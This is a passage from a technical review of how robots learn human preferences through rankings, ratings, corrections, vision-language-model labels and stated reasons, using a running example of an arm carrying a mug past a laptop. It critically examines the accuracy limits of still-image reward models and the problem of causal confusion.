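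Kharyal and colleagues cite user studies by White and colleagues (2024) in which participants found ratings less mentally demanding than comparisons. That doesn't make ratings more consistent, and Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because raters' standards can drift. R4 allows for some drift by letting raters add or merge classes during training. In tests on six simulated movement tasks, its final scores were higher than those of all four competing methods on four tasks. Each method received the same number of ratings or comparisons, although a comparison requires watching two runs. However, a program that knew the true reward supplied all the ratings, so the tests don't show how well R4 works with people whose standards change.

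People also reveal preferences when they stop a robot and correct it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They drew two kinds of comparison from each correction. For the first, they assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned. For the second, they assumed that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the person stepped in, so they ranked each moment above the next.

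If somebody pushes the arm away as it approaches the laptop, the first kind of comparison ranks the new route above the old one. The second kind penalises each step towards the laptop, including steps the person hadn't yet objected to. That is reasonable if the person was watching closely, but it produces false preferences if they had only just looked up, or stopped the robot to answer the phone.

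In the trials used to choose the model's settings, comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while comparisons from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Combining both kinds worked well on both tasks, even with people whose corrections Wang and Fitzgerald had left out of training. The model also received the true goals during training, so the goal test is a less direct measure of preference learning than it sounds. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control the arm, so it is unclear whether those values would reduce the need for corrections.

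### Labels from rules and vision-language models

Software can label far more runs than people can watch. A VLM can compare two images or videos directly, as in RL-VLM-F, or researchers can write rules that produce labels automatically. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, use rules to train a model that then labels new pairs of videos. A script performs simulated tasks at three levels. In an expert run, it finishes the task. In a medium run, it stops after half the stages, for example after grasping a drawer handle but before pulling it. In a random run, the arm moves aimlessly. Three rules then supply the labels:

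- When both videos show the task in the instruction, the expert run beats the medium run, and the medium run beats the random one.
- When both videos show the same task but the instruction describes a different one, they are equal.
- When only one video comes from the task in the instruction, that video wins, even if it shows random movement and the other shows an expert.

These rules teach the model to match a video to an instruction and to recognise progress, but they don't always match people's judgments. Given the instruction "open the drawer", a person may well prefer an arm that neatly closes a door to one that flails around near the drawer, since neither opens the drawer and the flailing might break something. The rules also don't compare different successful ways of opening a drawer.

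The trained model's labels matched a script's labels on 93% of pairs for pressing a button, 96% for closing a drawer and 100% for closing a door. No person supplied the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. To measure that, researchers would have to give a VLM and people the same pairs and the same question. They would also need to know how often two people agree with each other, because a VLM can't be expected to agree with people more often than that.

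Labels can be useful for training without matching the reference labels exactly, so the robot's success rate doesn't show how closely they match. With one training method, the success rate for pressing a button was 73% using the script's labels and 90% using the model's labels, although the two sets disagreed on 7% of pairs.

### Choosing a question worth asking

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so active querying selects those whose answers could change what the robot does. In the version by Myers and colleagues, the robot starts with a set of possible goals or preferences and a probability for each. For each possible question, it calculates how each answer would change those probabilities and how much better its next action would then be on average. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds a set threshold.

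Suppose a robot carrying the mug estimates that its user is equally likely to be worried about the laptop or in a hurry. The table gives an invented value for each route.

| User | Around the laptop | Over the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about the laptop | 10 | 0 |
| In a hurry | 4 | 8 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it should go around, which has an average value of 7. If it asks which route the user prefers and gets a reliable answer, it can always take that route, for an average of (10 + 8) / 2 = 9, so the question is worth 2 points. If users give the wrong answer one time in ten, the question is worth 1.3. Asking about two routes around the laptop that differ by a centimetre is worth nothing, because the answer wouldn't help the robot decide between going around and going over.

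Myers and colleagues saw a similar case in a driving simulator. A car is stuck behind a slower one and can't move further left. An aggressive driver would move right and overtake, while a cautious one would slow down. The system asks which action to take because the answer reveals something about the driver that will matter again later in the trip.

A system usually learns very little from asking the same question twice in a row. In a study with 22 people, a simpler method that asked whenever the system was uncertain averaged 10.3 questions, about 8.5 of which were repeats. The method based on expected improvement averaged 8.2 questions and never repeated one. Its cars' speeds differed from what people wanted by 8% on average, compared with 15% for the simpler method. Participants also rated it higher for asking at important moments, at 5.3 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale.

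A choice such as "slow down or move right?" is easy to understand, but a choice between two small next movements of a robot arm is much harder to judge. Myers and colleagues suggest showing both options in a simulator. Their method also assumes that the person answers immediately, which someone in a moving car may not be able to do.

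## What does a still image leave out?

A judge knows only what the display shows of a robot's behaviour, and the reward model's input may contain even less. A person can watch all four mug trips from start to finish and rank them, while the model trained on that ranking receives only the last frame of each trip. This is a case of partial observability, meaning that the model's input is not enough to establish the facts that matter to the judgement.

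### Same input, same score

A reward model returns one score for each input, so two executions that give it the same input must get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A larger network or more rankings would not change this.

The argument also limits the model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it picks the execution people prefer. Let q be the share of pairs whose two executions give the model the same input. The model can only guess on those pairs, so it will get half of them right on average. Even if it gets every other pair right, its expected accuracy is at most 1 − q/2.

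accuracy ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/2 = 1 − q/2

If q is 0.4, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. If people sometimes contradict themselves, the true ceiling is lower.

Pairs whose two inputs differ only in irrelevant details also count towards q. For example, two photographs of one scene always differ slightly in camera noise. A large network could memorise which noise went with which answer in its training data, but that wouldn't help with new pairs.

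The ranking of the mug trips implies six pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs each kind of input can separate, assuming the arm moves at a steady speed and the camera angle shows whether it goes over the laptop or around it.

| Input to the model | Pairs that look the same | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame | all six | 50% |
| Last frame with the arm's path drawn on it | A and B, C and D | 83% |
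| Eight evenly spaced frames from the trip | A and B, C and D | 83% |
| Video with the time of each frame | none | 100% |

The eight evenly spaced frames in the third row can leave out a difference in speed, which may be surprising because eight frames sound like a video. If the slow trip A takes 40 seconds and the quick trip B takes 20, the frames show the arm in the same eight places on both trips.

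A still-image reward model can also score every frame of a trip and add up the scores. It can then learn to give low scores to the frames in trips C and D that show the mug above the keyboard. The total still can't reflect the order of events, because the scores add up to the same number in any order. A recording of a drawer opening has the same frames when played backwards, so both versions would get the same total, although one ends with the drawer open and the other with it closed.

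### What one frame does show

The last frame of a run can show much of what people want, such as an open drawer, a folded cloth, or a mug upright on the table. If people care only about such outcomes, q may be close to zero and the last frame may be enough. In the experiment by Katkuri and colleagues, rankings of single images were enough to train a simulated arm to open a drawer in most attempts.

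A frame can also contain traces of earlier events. A puddle suggests that the arm tilted the mug or moved too fast, and a shifted laptop suggests a collision. Such traces raise the best possible accuracy. Suppose 40% of pairs differ only in manner, but a trace points to the preferred trip in 70% of those pairs. Accuracy can then reach 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%, instead of 80%.

But a trace is only correlated with the behaviour people care about. A model that marks down quick trips because of their puddles has learned to penalise puddles. If the mug has a lid, a quick trip leaves no puddle, so the image gives no basis for a lower score. The same problem arises with half-full mugs, which spill less at any speed.

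### What would restore the missing information?

The table lists what the last frame tends to leave out and which additions would capture it. "More cameras" refers to extra views of the final moment, while the other three columns refer to recordings of the whole run.

| Missing information | Video | More cameras | Joint readings | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and smoothness | yes, with frame times | no | yes, for the arm | very little |
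| Order of steps | yes | no | partly | partly |
| Path taken | yes | no | yes, for the arm | no |
| Earlier events | if a frame catches them | no | sometimes | if they involved contact |
| Hidden objects | if they were visible earlier | often | no | only on contact |
| Contact force and grip | only visible effects | only visible effects | partly | yes |

A model can recover speed only if its input includes the time between frames. Measuring smoothness also requires frequent frames, because a jerk that lasts a tenth of a second can easily fall between frames taken once a second. Joint readings are better for this because the robot records them many times a second, but they measure only the arm's motion, not the coffee sloshing in the mug.

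The order of steps can matter even when a still image of the result doesn't show it. A robot that handles raw chicken and then bread leaves the same two plates as one that handles the bread first, but most people would eat the bread only if it was handled first. A video shows the order. Joint readings show that the arm moved left and then right, but not what was on either side.

The arm's path is also easy to recover from joint readings, which give the gripper's position in three dimensions. Video from a single camera may leave some doubt about depth, but a second camera that films the whole movement usually removes it.

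A still image leaves out accidents that the robot has since tidied up. A fork that the robot dropped on the floor and put back on the table looks like one that never fell. A video reveals the fall only if one of its frames shows it, while a touch sensor in the gripper would register the moment the fork slipped out.

A second camera often reveals an object hidden behind another. Researchers can measure how much a model depends on one view by blocking that view. No outside camera can show what is inside a closed drawer, but earlier video may show what went in. The model then has to retain that information until it becomes relevant.

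Force is the hardest property to recover from images. A gripper holding an egg gently looks almost the same as one about to crack it. Torque readings from the arm's joints give a rough estimate of the force, and fingertip sensors can measure it directly.

### Comparing single images

The method called RL-VLM-F shows how far single images can go. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *RL-VLM-F* (2024), replaced the human judge with a VLM, which needs only a written goal and the robot's camera images. The method works as follows:

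1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the system stores its camera images.
2. The system draws two stored images and asks the VLM to describe each one, and to say whether they differ in how well they achieve a goal such as folding a cloth diagonally.
3. A second prompt repeats the VLM's analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the goal is better achieved in the first image, 1 if it is better achieved in the second, and −1 if there is no difference or the VLM is unsure.
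4. A reward model trains on these labels, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

Wang and colleagues report that the method beat every competing method on all seven tasks and, on six of them, matched or exceeded a version that used correct preference labels. These are good results for tasks whose goal is visible in an image, including cloth folding, which is hard to describe with a few measurements. But the prompts cover only the goal, so −1 is the correct label for all six pairs of last frames from the mug trips.

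### Comparing whole videos

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a newer reward model to compare videos, starting from a VLM with about four billion parameters. The model takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and outputs the probability that the first video shows the task done better. For each frame of the first video, it also outputs a progress score between 0 and 1 and a judgement of whether the task is complete.

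ROBOMETER's preference loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. But a Bradley-Terry model scores each video separately and subtracts one score from the other, while ROBOMETER's network processes both videos together, so it can compare them frame by frame. Liang and colleagues tested both versions on failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same tasks. They measured how well each version's scores matched the correct order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The version with joint processing reached 0.64 and the Bradley-Terry version 0.33.

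The drawback of processing two runs jointly is that it produces a probability for the pair, not a score for each run. ROBOMETER therefore uses its progress scores to reward a robot in training.

The progress loss trains those scores on successful demonstrations. The target for frame t out of T is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives each a probability. For a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the bins on either side of it each get half the probability. The progress score is the average of the bins' centres, weighted by their probabilities. The target measures elapsed time rather than task progress, so it keeps rising even if the demonstrator stops to think.

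A third loss trains the output for task completion, and the total is the sum of all three.

The training data contain about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated runs. Nobody ranked them for this project. Liang and colleagues built the pairs in three ways:

- For the same instruction, a successful run beats a failed one, and a run with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score. Some of these scores come from people who judged how far a robot got with its task in RoboArena, a shared evaluation of robot policies.
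- A run of the task in the instruction beats a run of a different task.
- A successful run played forwards beats an edited version in which part or all of it plays backwards.

A model that received only one frame couldn't properly learn the last rule, which depends on the order of frames. None of the rules covers how the robot carries out a task. Two successful runs of the same task have equal progress, so the first rule would never produce a comparison between mug trips A and D.

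The choice of frames also hides some of the manner. The researchers gave every video eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. This is sensible when failed runs tend to be longer, but it also removes information about overall speed. The progress scores omit speed too, because the model calculates each one from frames spread evenly between the start of the run and the current moment. Trips A and B would therefore get the same progress score at the same point along the route.

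### How much of the gap comes from the video?

Liang and colleagues compared ROBOMETER with RL-VLM-F on six datasets they had collected and kept out of training. For each dataset, they drew 500 pairs of runs that differed in quality and 500 pairs that showed different tasks. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the correct run.

| Dataset | Quality: RL-VLM-F | Quality: ROBOMETER | Task: RL-VLM-F | Task: ROBOMETER |
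|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 52.1 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| USC Koch | 54.4 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| USC Trossen | 66.7 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 99.0 |
| USC xArm | 48.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 98.2 |
| MIT Franka | 54.4 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 98.4 |
| UTD SO-101 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 55.5 | 82.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 |

Some of these percentages can't come from exactly 500 pairs. For example, 88.9% of 500 is 444.5. The smaller datasets probably supplied fewer than 500 pairs, which makes their figures less certain.

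ROBOMETER clearly did better, but the gap is not due to video alone, because the two methods also differ in their training. In this test, RL-VLM-F was GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose VLM, given a fixed prompt and the last frame of each run. It had no training on robot comparisons, whereas ROBOMETER had trained on many pairs built by much the same rules as the test pairs, matching successes with failures and one task with another.

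The accuracy ceiling also suggests that missing information explains only part of the gap. If it were the only problem, an average of 55.5% would mean that the last frames looked the same in 89% of the quality pairs. That seems unlikely for tasks such as folding a towel or putting bread in an oven, where the last frame should usually show whether the robot succeeded. The pairs with different tasks are stronger evidence, because RL-VLM-F picked the right run in only 65.1% of them even though a folded towel looks nothing like a plate in a sink.

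The scoring may also account for some of the errors. The prompt allowed GPT-5-mini to answer that it saw no difference, but accuracy counted only answers that matched the correct order. If no-difference answers counted as mistakes, the still-image method scored zero on pairs where random guessing would have been right half the time. That could explain how its accuracy fell below 50% on one dataset.

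ROBOMETER's results show how much training matters when the input stays the same. With eight frames and the progress loss alone, it scored 0.29 on the scale described above for matching the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful runs. Adding the preference loss raised the score to 0.51, and adding failed runs to the data raised it to 0.64. Leaving out the backwards videos lowered the full version's score to 0.48. A better test of what video adds would retrain ROBOMETER on only the last frame of each run, keeping the data and losses the same as far as possible. The ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system, vary the training pairs, the losses and the network instead.

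### Drawing the motion on the image

A test of a different method comes closer to changing only the input. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) drew the path of the robot's gripper onto the last frame before showing it to a VLM. The system records the gripper's position throughout the run, uses the camera's known position and lens to calculate where each point appears in the image, and joins the points with a line. The line changes from bright yellow at the start to a darker colour at the end, so it shows the path's direction as well as its shape.

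The VLM, GPT-4o, then compared two such images with the same two-step prompting as in RL-VLM-F. On pairs with nearly identical end states, it was 68% accurate with plain last frames and 84% accurate with the drawn paths. The model and the form of the questions stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the path contained useful information.

This result is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the correct answers came from the simulator's built-in reward for tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a ball into a goal, which mostly measures progress on the task. The drawn path may have helped the VLM judge how close the arm had come to the handle, rather than which route a person would prefer. Singh and colleagues also discarded every pair for which the VLM reported no difference. If the drawn paths changed which pairs were discarded, the two percentages describe somewhat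 different sets of pairs.

Only the VLM that provides the labels receives the line. The reward model trained on those labels scores the robot's states and actions, so its limitations are different. With the full method, success rates rose from below 50% to around 80%. This gain can't be credited to the drawn paths alone, because the method also adds a term to the reward model's training that takes account of how the current policy's own runs score.

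The line shows only the gripper's path and, like any path drawn on a photo, doesn't show speed. If the arm drops a cube halfway and continues without it, the line looks the same as on a successful trip, although the last frame may show the cube in the wrong place. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble when something blocks the view or the camera is at an unusual angle, and that long tasks with many intermediate goals may need more detailed feedback. They chose one annotated image partly because sending the VLM several images per run would cost more.

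### Scoring movement between frames

Another approach scores the motion itself. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, published in February, train a model on videos of people doing a task, such as opening a microwave. Software tracks points on the relevant objects, and the model learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. When the robot tries the task, the system compares the predicted movement of each point with the movement it observes:

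reward for a step = sum over all points of max(cos(angle between predicted and observed movement), 0)

Suppose the model predicts that a point on the microwave door will move four pixels to the right.

| Observed movement | Reward for this point |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels right | 1 |
| 2 pixels right | 1 |
| 2 pixels right and 2 pixels up | 0.71 |
| 3 pixels left | 0 |

The first two rows get the same reward because the cosine depends only on direction, which no single frame contains. The method leaves out speed. On mug trips A and B, every step in the predicted direction would earn the same reward, and the slow trip would get a higher total only because it has more steps.

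Verghese and Atkeson designed the method to avoid a weakness of rewards based on elapsed time. If a person in a training video stops to answer the phone, a model that measures the time left in the video will undervalue every frame before the call. The motion model makes an error only at the step where the pause occurs. Because it tracks objects, it also gives no reward to a robot that makes the right gesture without moving the door. Verghese and Atkeson report that a real robot, starting from a policy trained on ten demonstrations, improved its success rate on a task by over 30% with about an hour of practice.

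Here, "preference" means whatever people did in the videos, rather than a choice between two executions as in a ranking. But people don't always want a robot to behave as they do. The reward also depends only on two neighbouring frames and on how far through the task the robot is, so a robot that spilled the coffee ten seconds ago still gets the full reward for its next good step.

### Hidden states and forgotten events

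*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely a model can recover a reward from the current camera images. The model takes a written goal and two images of the same moment, one from a camera on the gripper. It learned from pairs of moments in 24 simulated tasks, and the researchers ordered the moments in each pair by the simulator's reward. That reward depends on the objects' exact positions, so the test measures how much of this information the two views contain.

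The model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the rewards differed by 6% to 70% of their full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, even though these should be easier to detect. Krack and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. Once the robot had solved a task, it began to move at random, which could undo the solution. Two moments could then look very similar even though only one counted as solved. For instance, the model could not detect exactly when an object slipped from the gripper.

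They also say that, in general, their model can give the same reward to identical images even when a relevant but hidden part of the scene differs. Two camera views reduced the problem, and in their simulated tasks the cameras usually showed everything. For other settings, they suggest giving the model a memory or letting it process the whole trajectory.

Whole trajectories help only if the model receives enough frames from each one. In a one-minute run, eight evenly spaced frames are about 8.6 seconds apart, so a half-second knock has about a 6% chance of appearing in any of them. ROBOMETER always includes the current frame when it scores a run in progress, so it can react to the knock as it happens, but a few seconds later that frame will probably no longer be among the eight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling limits the model's memory of important past events in very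 long or partly visible tasks.

### Touch and force

ROBOMETER, Rewarding DINO and the motion-prediction reward all take camera images, so none of them measures force. Liang and colleagues write that their model has no direct access to contact forces, how stable a grasp is or how much an object gives under pressure. The model may miss failures with these causes until they become visible. A robot that holds the mug too loosely can therefore get a good score until the mug slips. The improvements they suggest include more detailed modelling of time and better collections of failed runs, which might help the model recognise the first visible signs of a bad grip, but it still couldn't measure the grip itself.

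Adding a touch sensor to the reward model's input helps little unless the labels also depend on what the sensor measures. When a robot hands someone a mug, the person feels whether the gripper lets go smoothly or pulls back. Someone watching on video doesn't feel this and may rank a smooth release and a rough one as equal. A model trained on the viewer's rankings would therefore learn little from the force readings, however accurate. The person who took the mug can provide rankings that depend on force, but the sensor still records only how hard the gripper pulled, not why the person minded.

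## Can rankings reveal why people prefer an action?

A ranking can rule out some reasons for a preference, but several usually remain, even if the reward model receives everything the person saw. Suppose the laptop is on the left half of the table, trips A and B pass it on the right, and trips C and D cross the left half. A reward for keeping liquids away from electronics ranks A and B above C and D, and so does a reward for keeping to the right side of the table. If both rewards also include the same small penalty for speed, both produce the order A, B, C, D.

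The two rewards disagree as soon as somebody moves the laptop. The table shows which route three possible rules favour in four scenes.

| Rule | Laptop on the left | Laptop on the right | Phone on the left, no laptop | Laptop on the left, empty mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the right side of the table | right | right | right | right |
| Keep the arm away from laptops | right | left | either | right |
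| Keep liquids away from electronics | right | left | right | either |

If the laptop is on the right and the person picks the left route, they can't be following the rule about the right side of the table. Telling the other two rules apart requires a phone or an empty mug.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes each comparison as narrowing the set of possible rewards to those that score the chosen trajectory at least as high as the rejected one. A comparison with the laptop on the left removes none of the three rules.

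### Why more of the same comparisons don't help

Suppose each rule gives its favoured route a reward 2 higher than the other route's, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person picks the favoured route 88% of the time. With the laptop on the left, the rule to avoid electronics and the rule to keep right both favour the right route, so even 1,000 answers leave their relative odds unchanged. With the laptop on the right, the probability that the person picks the left route is 88% under the electronics rule and 12% under the keep-right rule. If the two rules began equally likely, one answer changes the odds to 88:12 in favour of the rule it matches, and a second answer matching the same rule changes them to 98:2.

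*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Programs trained on the game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the program relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, mistakes in people's answers and missing information in the input can all make the problem worse in preference learning.

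Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured the effect with a simulated arm and two cubes. A program supplied the preferences, always choosing the trajectory that handled the larger cube. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model got 98% of pairs right with the original colours but only 54% after the swap. A version that worked from camera images got 83% and 17%. Since 17% is far worse than guessing, this version was mostly following the colour.

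The researchers also varied the amount of training data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. The baseline methods improved only slightly on the swapped pairs, as expected from the argument about the laptop.

### Asking about the doubtful feature

A robot can look for a comparison that would show why a person prefers an action. In the method by Merker and colleagues, the robot first learns from demonstrations, then sorts the measurable features of the task into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about features they demonstrated poorly, and assumes that irrelevant features have a weight near zero. It then uses active querying, favouring pairs of trajectories that differ in the features still in doubt.

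The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. If the person considers only the distance to the laptop, the robot learns nothing from comparing two trips that pass the laptop at the same distance, however much they differ in other ways.

In simulation, the method's rewards scored 13.0% higher than those of standard active querying after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. In a study with 12 participants, better-chosen questions and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward. The conditions were favourable, though, because Merker and colleagues told participants which four objectives to pursue and told the robot which feature was in doubt.

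Focusing on a single feature can also make the learned rewards worse. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method eventually had this effect, because people's answers no longer showed how to balance the doubtful feature against the rest. Some participants noticed this problem too, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also has the robot name the doubtful feature, but then asks for new demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who guided the arm by hand in that study rated the physical demand at 31.7, while people who answered comparisons in the later study rated it at 3.8. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

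All these questions are about features on a list. If the list includes the distance to the laptop but nothing about other electronics, the robot can't ask whether a phone matters.

### Rankings that teach a robot what to look at

A reward model that works from images has no such list. Its vision encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, determines which details the reward can use. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used human rankings to train the encoder itself. Their method, RAPL, extends work the group first published in 2023. It has four steps:

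1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. The encoder turns every frame into numbers. The distance between two videos is the lowest total cost of matching the frames of one to the frames of the other.
3. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is.
4. The robot's reward is how closely its own video matches the preferred behaviour, measured in the same way.

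Step 3 uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, with distances in place of scores:

P(second-best is closer) = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

Here d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the best video to the second-best and the worst. Distances of 1 and 3 give a probability of 88%. If the encoder doesn't distinguish the videos, training pushes it toward encoding a detail that differs between them.

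In the mug example, the trips are ranked A, B, C. Trip B has the same route as A, and C has the same speed as A. Training on this ranking therefore makes the encoder give route more weight than speed.

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a bag of crisps by imitating several people. The arm often squeezed the middle of the bag, but the user wanted it to hold the edge so that the crisps stayed whole. RAPL built a reward from 20 human rankings. The researchers used it to rank many more of the robot's attempts automatically, then adjusted the policy using those rankings. The arm then picked up the bag by its edge. The researchers also tested the method on picking up a cup and putting a fork into a bowl, and report that it needs only a fifth as many human rankings. This saves time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day.

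The encoder can produce the right grip by learning only that holding the edge looks like the preferred videos, without learning that crisps break. The difference would appear with a bag of socks, which the robot could safely squeeze in the middle, or a heavy bag that might tear at the edge. Rankings of crisp bags alone can't teach the robot when the preference stops applying.

### Adding a reason to each answer

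People can also state their reasons. In ReCouPLe, the method by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, each pairwise comparison comes with a sentence such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the space of numbers that describes trajectories. The reward then splits into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the part along the reason explain the preference, and penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remainder:

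penalty = (remainder for A − remainder for B)²

Suppose the trajectory with the larger cube gets 1.5 from the part along the reason and 0.5 from the remainder, while the one with the smaller cube gets 0.5 and 2.0. The totals are 2.0 and 2.5, so the model wrongly prefers the smaller cube. The penalty is 2.25. Training reduces it by bringing the remainders closer together, and also increases the larger cube's lead of 1.0 along the reason.

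This wouldn't solve the problem in a single task where the larger cube is always red. The network could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy both requirements. The researchers therefore trained on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red when the arm had to pick it up, but blue when the arm had to place it. The reason was the same in both tasks, but neither colour explains both sets of preferences. Varying the scenes helps rule out the wrong explanation, just as moving the laptop would.

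The table shows accuracy on pairs with swapped colours, averaged over three runs. The last three rows show reward models trained on both tasks.

| Method | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 94% |

These ReCouPLe figures come from the stricter of two versions. The looser version reached only 63% and 81%, although it did better in some other tests. The stricter version still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues generated every preference and reason automatically, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when people give vague or incomplete reasons.

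*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 pairwise comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's trajectories, in which people tagged the preferred trajectory with reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The researchers trained a reward model to predict both the preferences and the tags, then trained policies with this learned reward, at two different weights, alongside an ordinary task reward. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each policy's trajectories.

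| Reward model trained on | Lower weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons, with regularisation | 68% | 82% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with regularisation | 67% | 80% |

Regularisation penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. It uses no information about people's reasons, yet on its own it did about as well as the version that also used reasons. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by making the learned reward steadier. The model can also predict the tag "safe clearance" correctly while its reward depends on something else, because the tag and reward outputs share only part of the network.

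### Guessing the purpose from behaviour

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, have a language model infer the reason. The person provides demonstrations instead of rankings, and the robot learns a reward from them in the usual way. GIFT then carries this reward over to new objects. In the mug example, it would work like this:

1. The system pairs each demonstration with a default trajectory in the same scene, such as the shortest path.
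2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives both as lists of named measurements, such as the mug's closeness to the laptop at each moment. It suggests three purposes that could explain the difference, with the likeliest first. One might be to keep liquids away from electronics.
3. A second request turns these purposes into questions for grouping objects, such as "Would water damage this?"
4. When the robot meets new objects, a third request matches each one to an object from training that played the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. A phone counts as a laptop, while a wooden bowl is irrelevant.
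5. The original reward scores the new trajectory as if the phone were a laptop. Nobody has to retrain it.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated arm on four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. One baseline matched objects by appearance, another by the similarity of their descriptions, and a third used the same language model to match them without giving it a purpose. They measured how often the resulting reward was higher for the preferred trajectory in a pair. GIFT beat the best baseline by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the other two.

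In the backpack task, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush because it is an art supply should also pack modelling clay. But a toothbrush or a broomstick is more like a paintbrush in appearance or description than the clay is.

The researchers repeated two tasks with a real Franka arm. For each task, they compared four trajectories, each moving a different object that the robot had not encountered in training. GIFT's reward favoured moving modelling clay when the purpose was to pack art supplies, and an iPhone when the purpose was to store valuables. This small test concerns only which object to move, not how to move it.

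Amin and colleagues also prove that, if the reward is smooth enough, GIFT's substitutions can change it only by a limited amount, which depends on how similar the matched objects are. But this limit is relative to the original learned reward, not to what the person wants. The language model also determines which objects count as similar, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a wrong guess about the purpose.

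### Instructions and corrections in words

Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or Masked IRL, combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a robot's situation with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of a person, a laptop and the table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any change in the reward:

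masking loss = sum over irrelevant numbers of |reward with noise − reward without noise|

This removes rewards that depend on where the person stood during the demonstrations, but not the rule about keeping to the right side of the table. That rule uses only the gripper's position, which the language model has to mark as relevant because the distance to the laptop depends on it. The training scenes still have to show the laptop in different places, as they did in these experiments.

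In simulation, a method that used the instructions without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the method with masks. For the real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. When the learned rewards were used to choose among test trajectories, masks from the language model cut the chosen trajectory's shortfall from the best available one by 44.8%.

Instructions can also be incomplete. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. On six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

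*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses verbal corrections to decide which features matter and demonstrations to set their weights. Given the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature if it is missing, broaden that feature to cover other electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl. In a simple simulated world that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX's reward scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them scored 0.83, and one that asked the language model for a complete new list scored 0.78.

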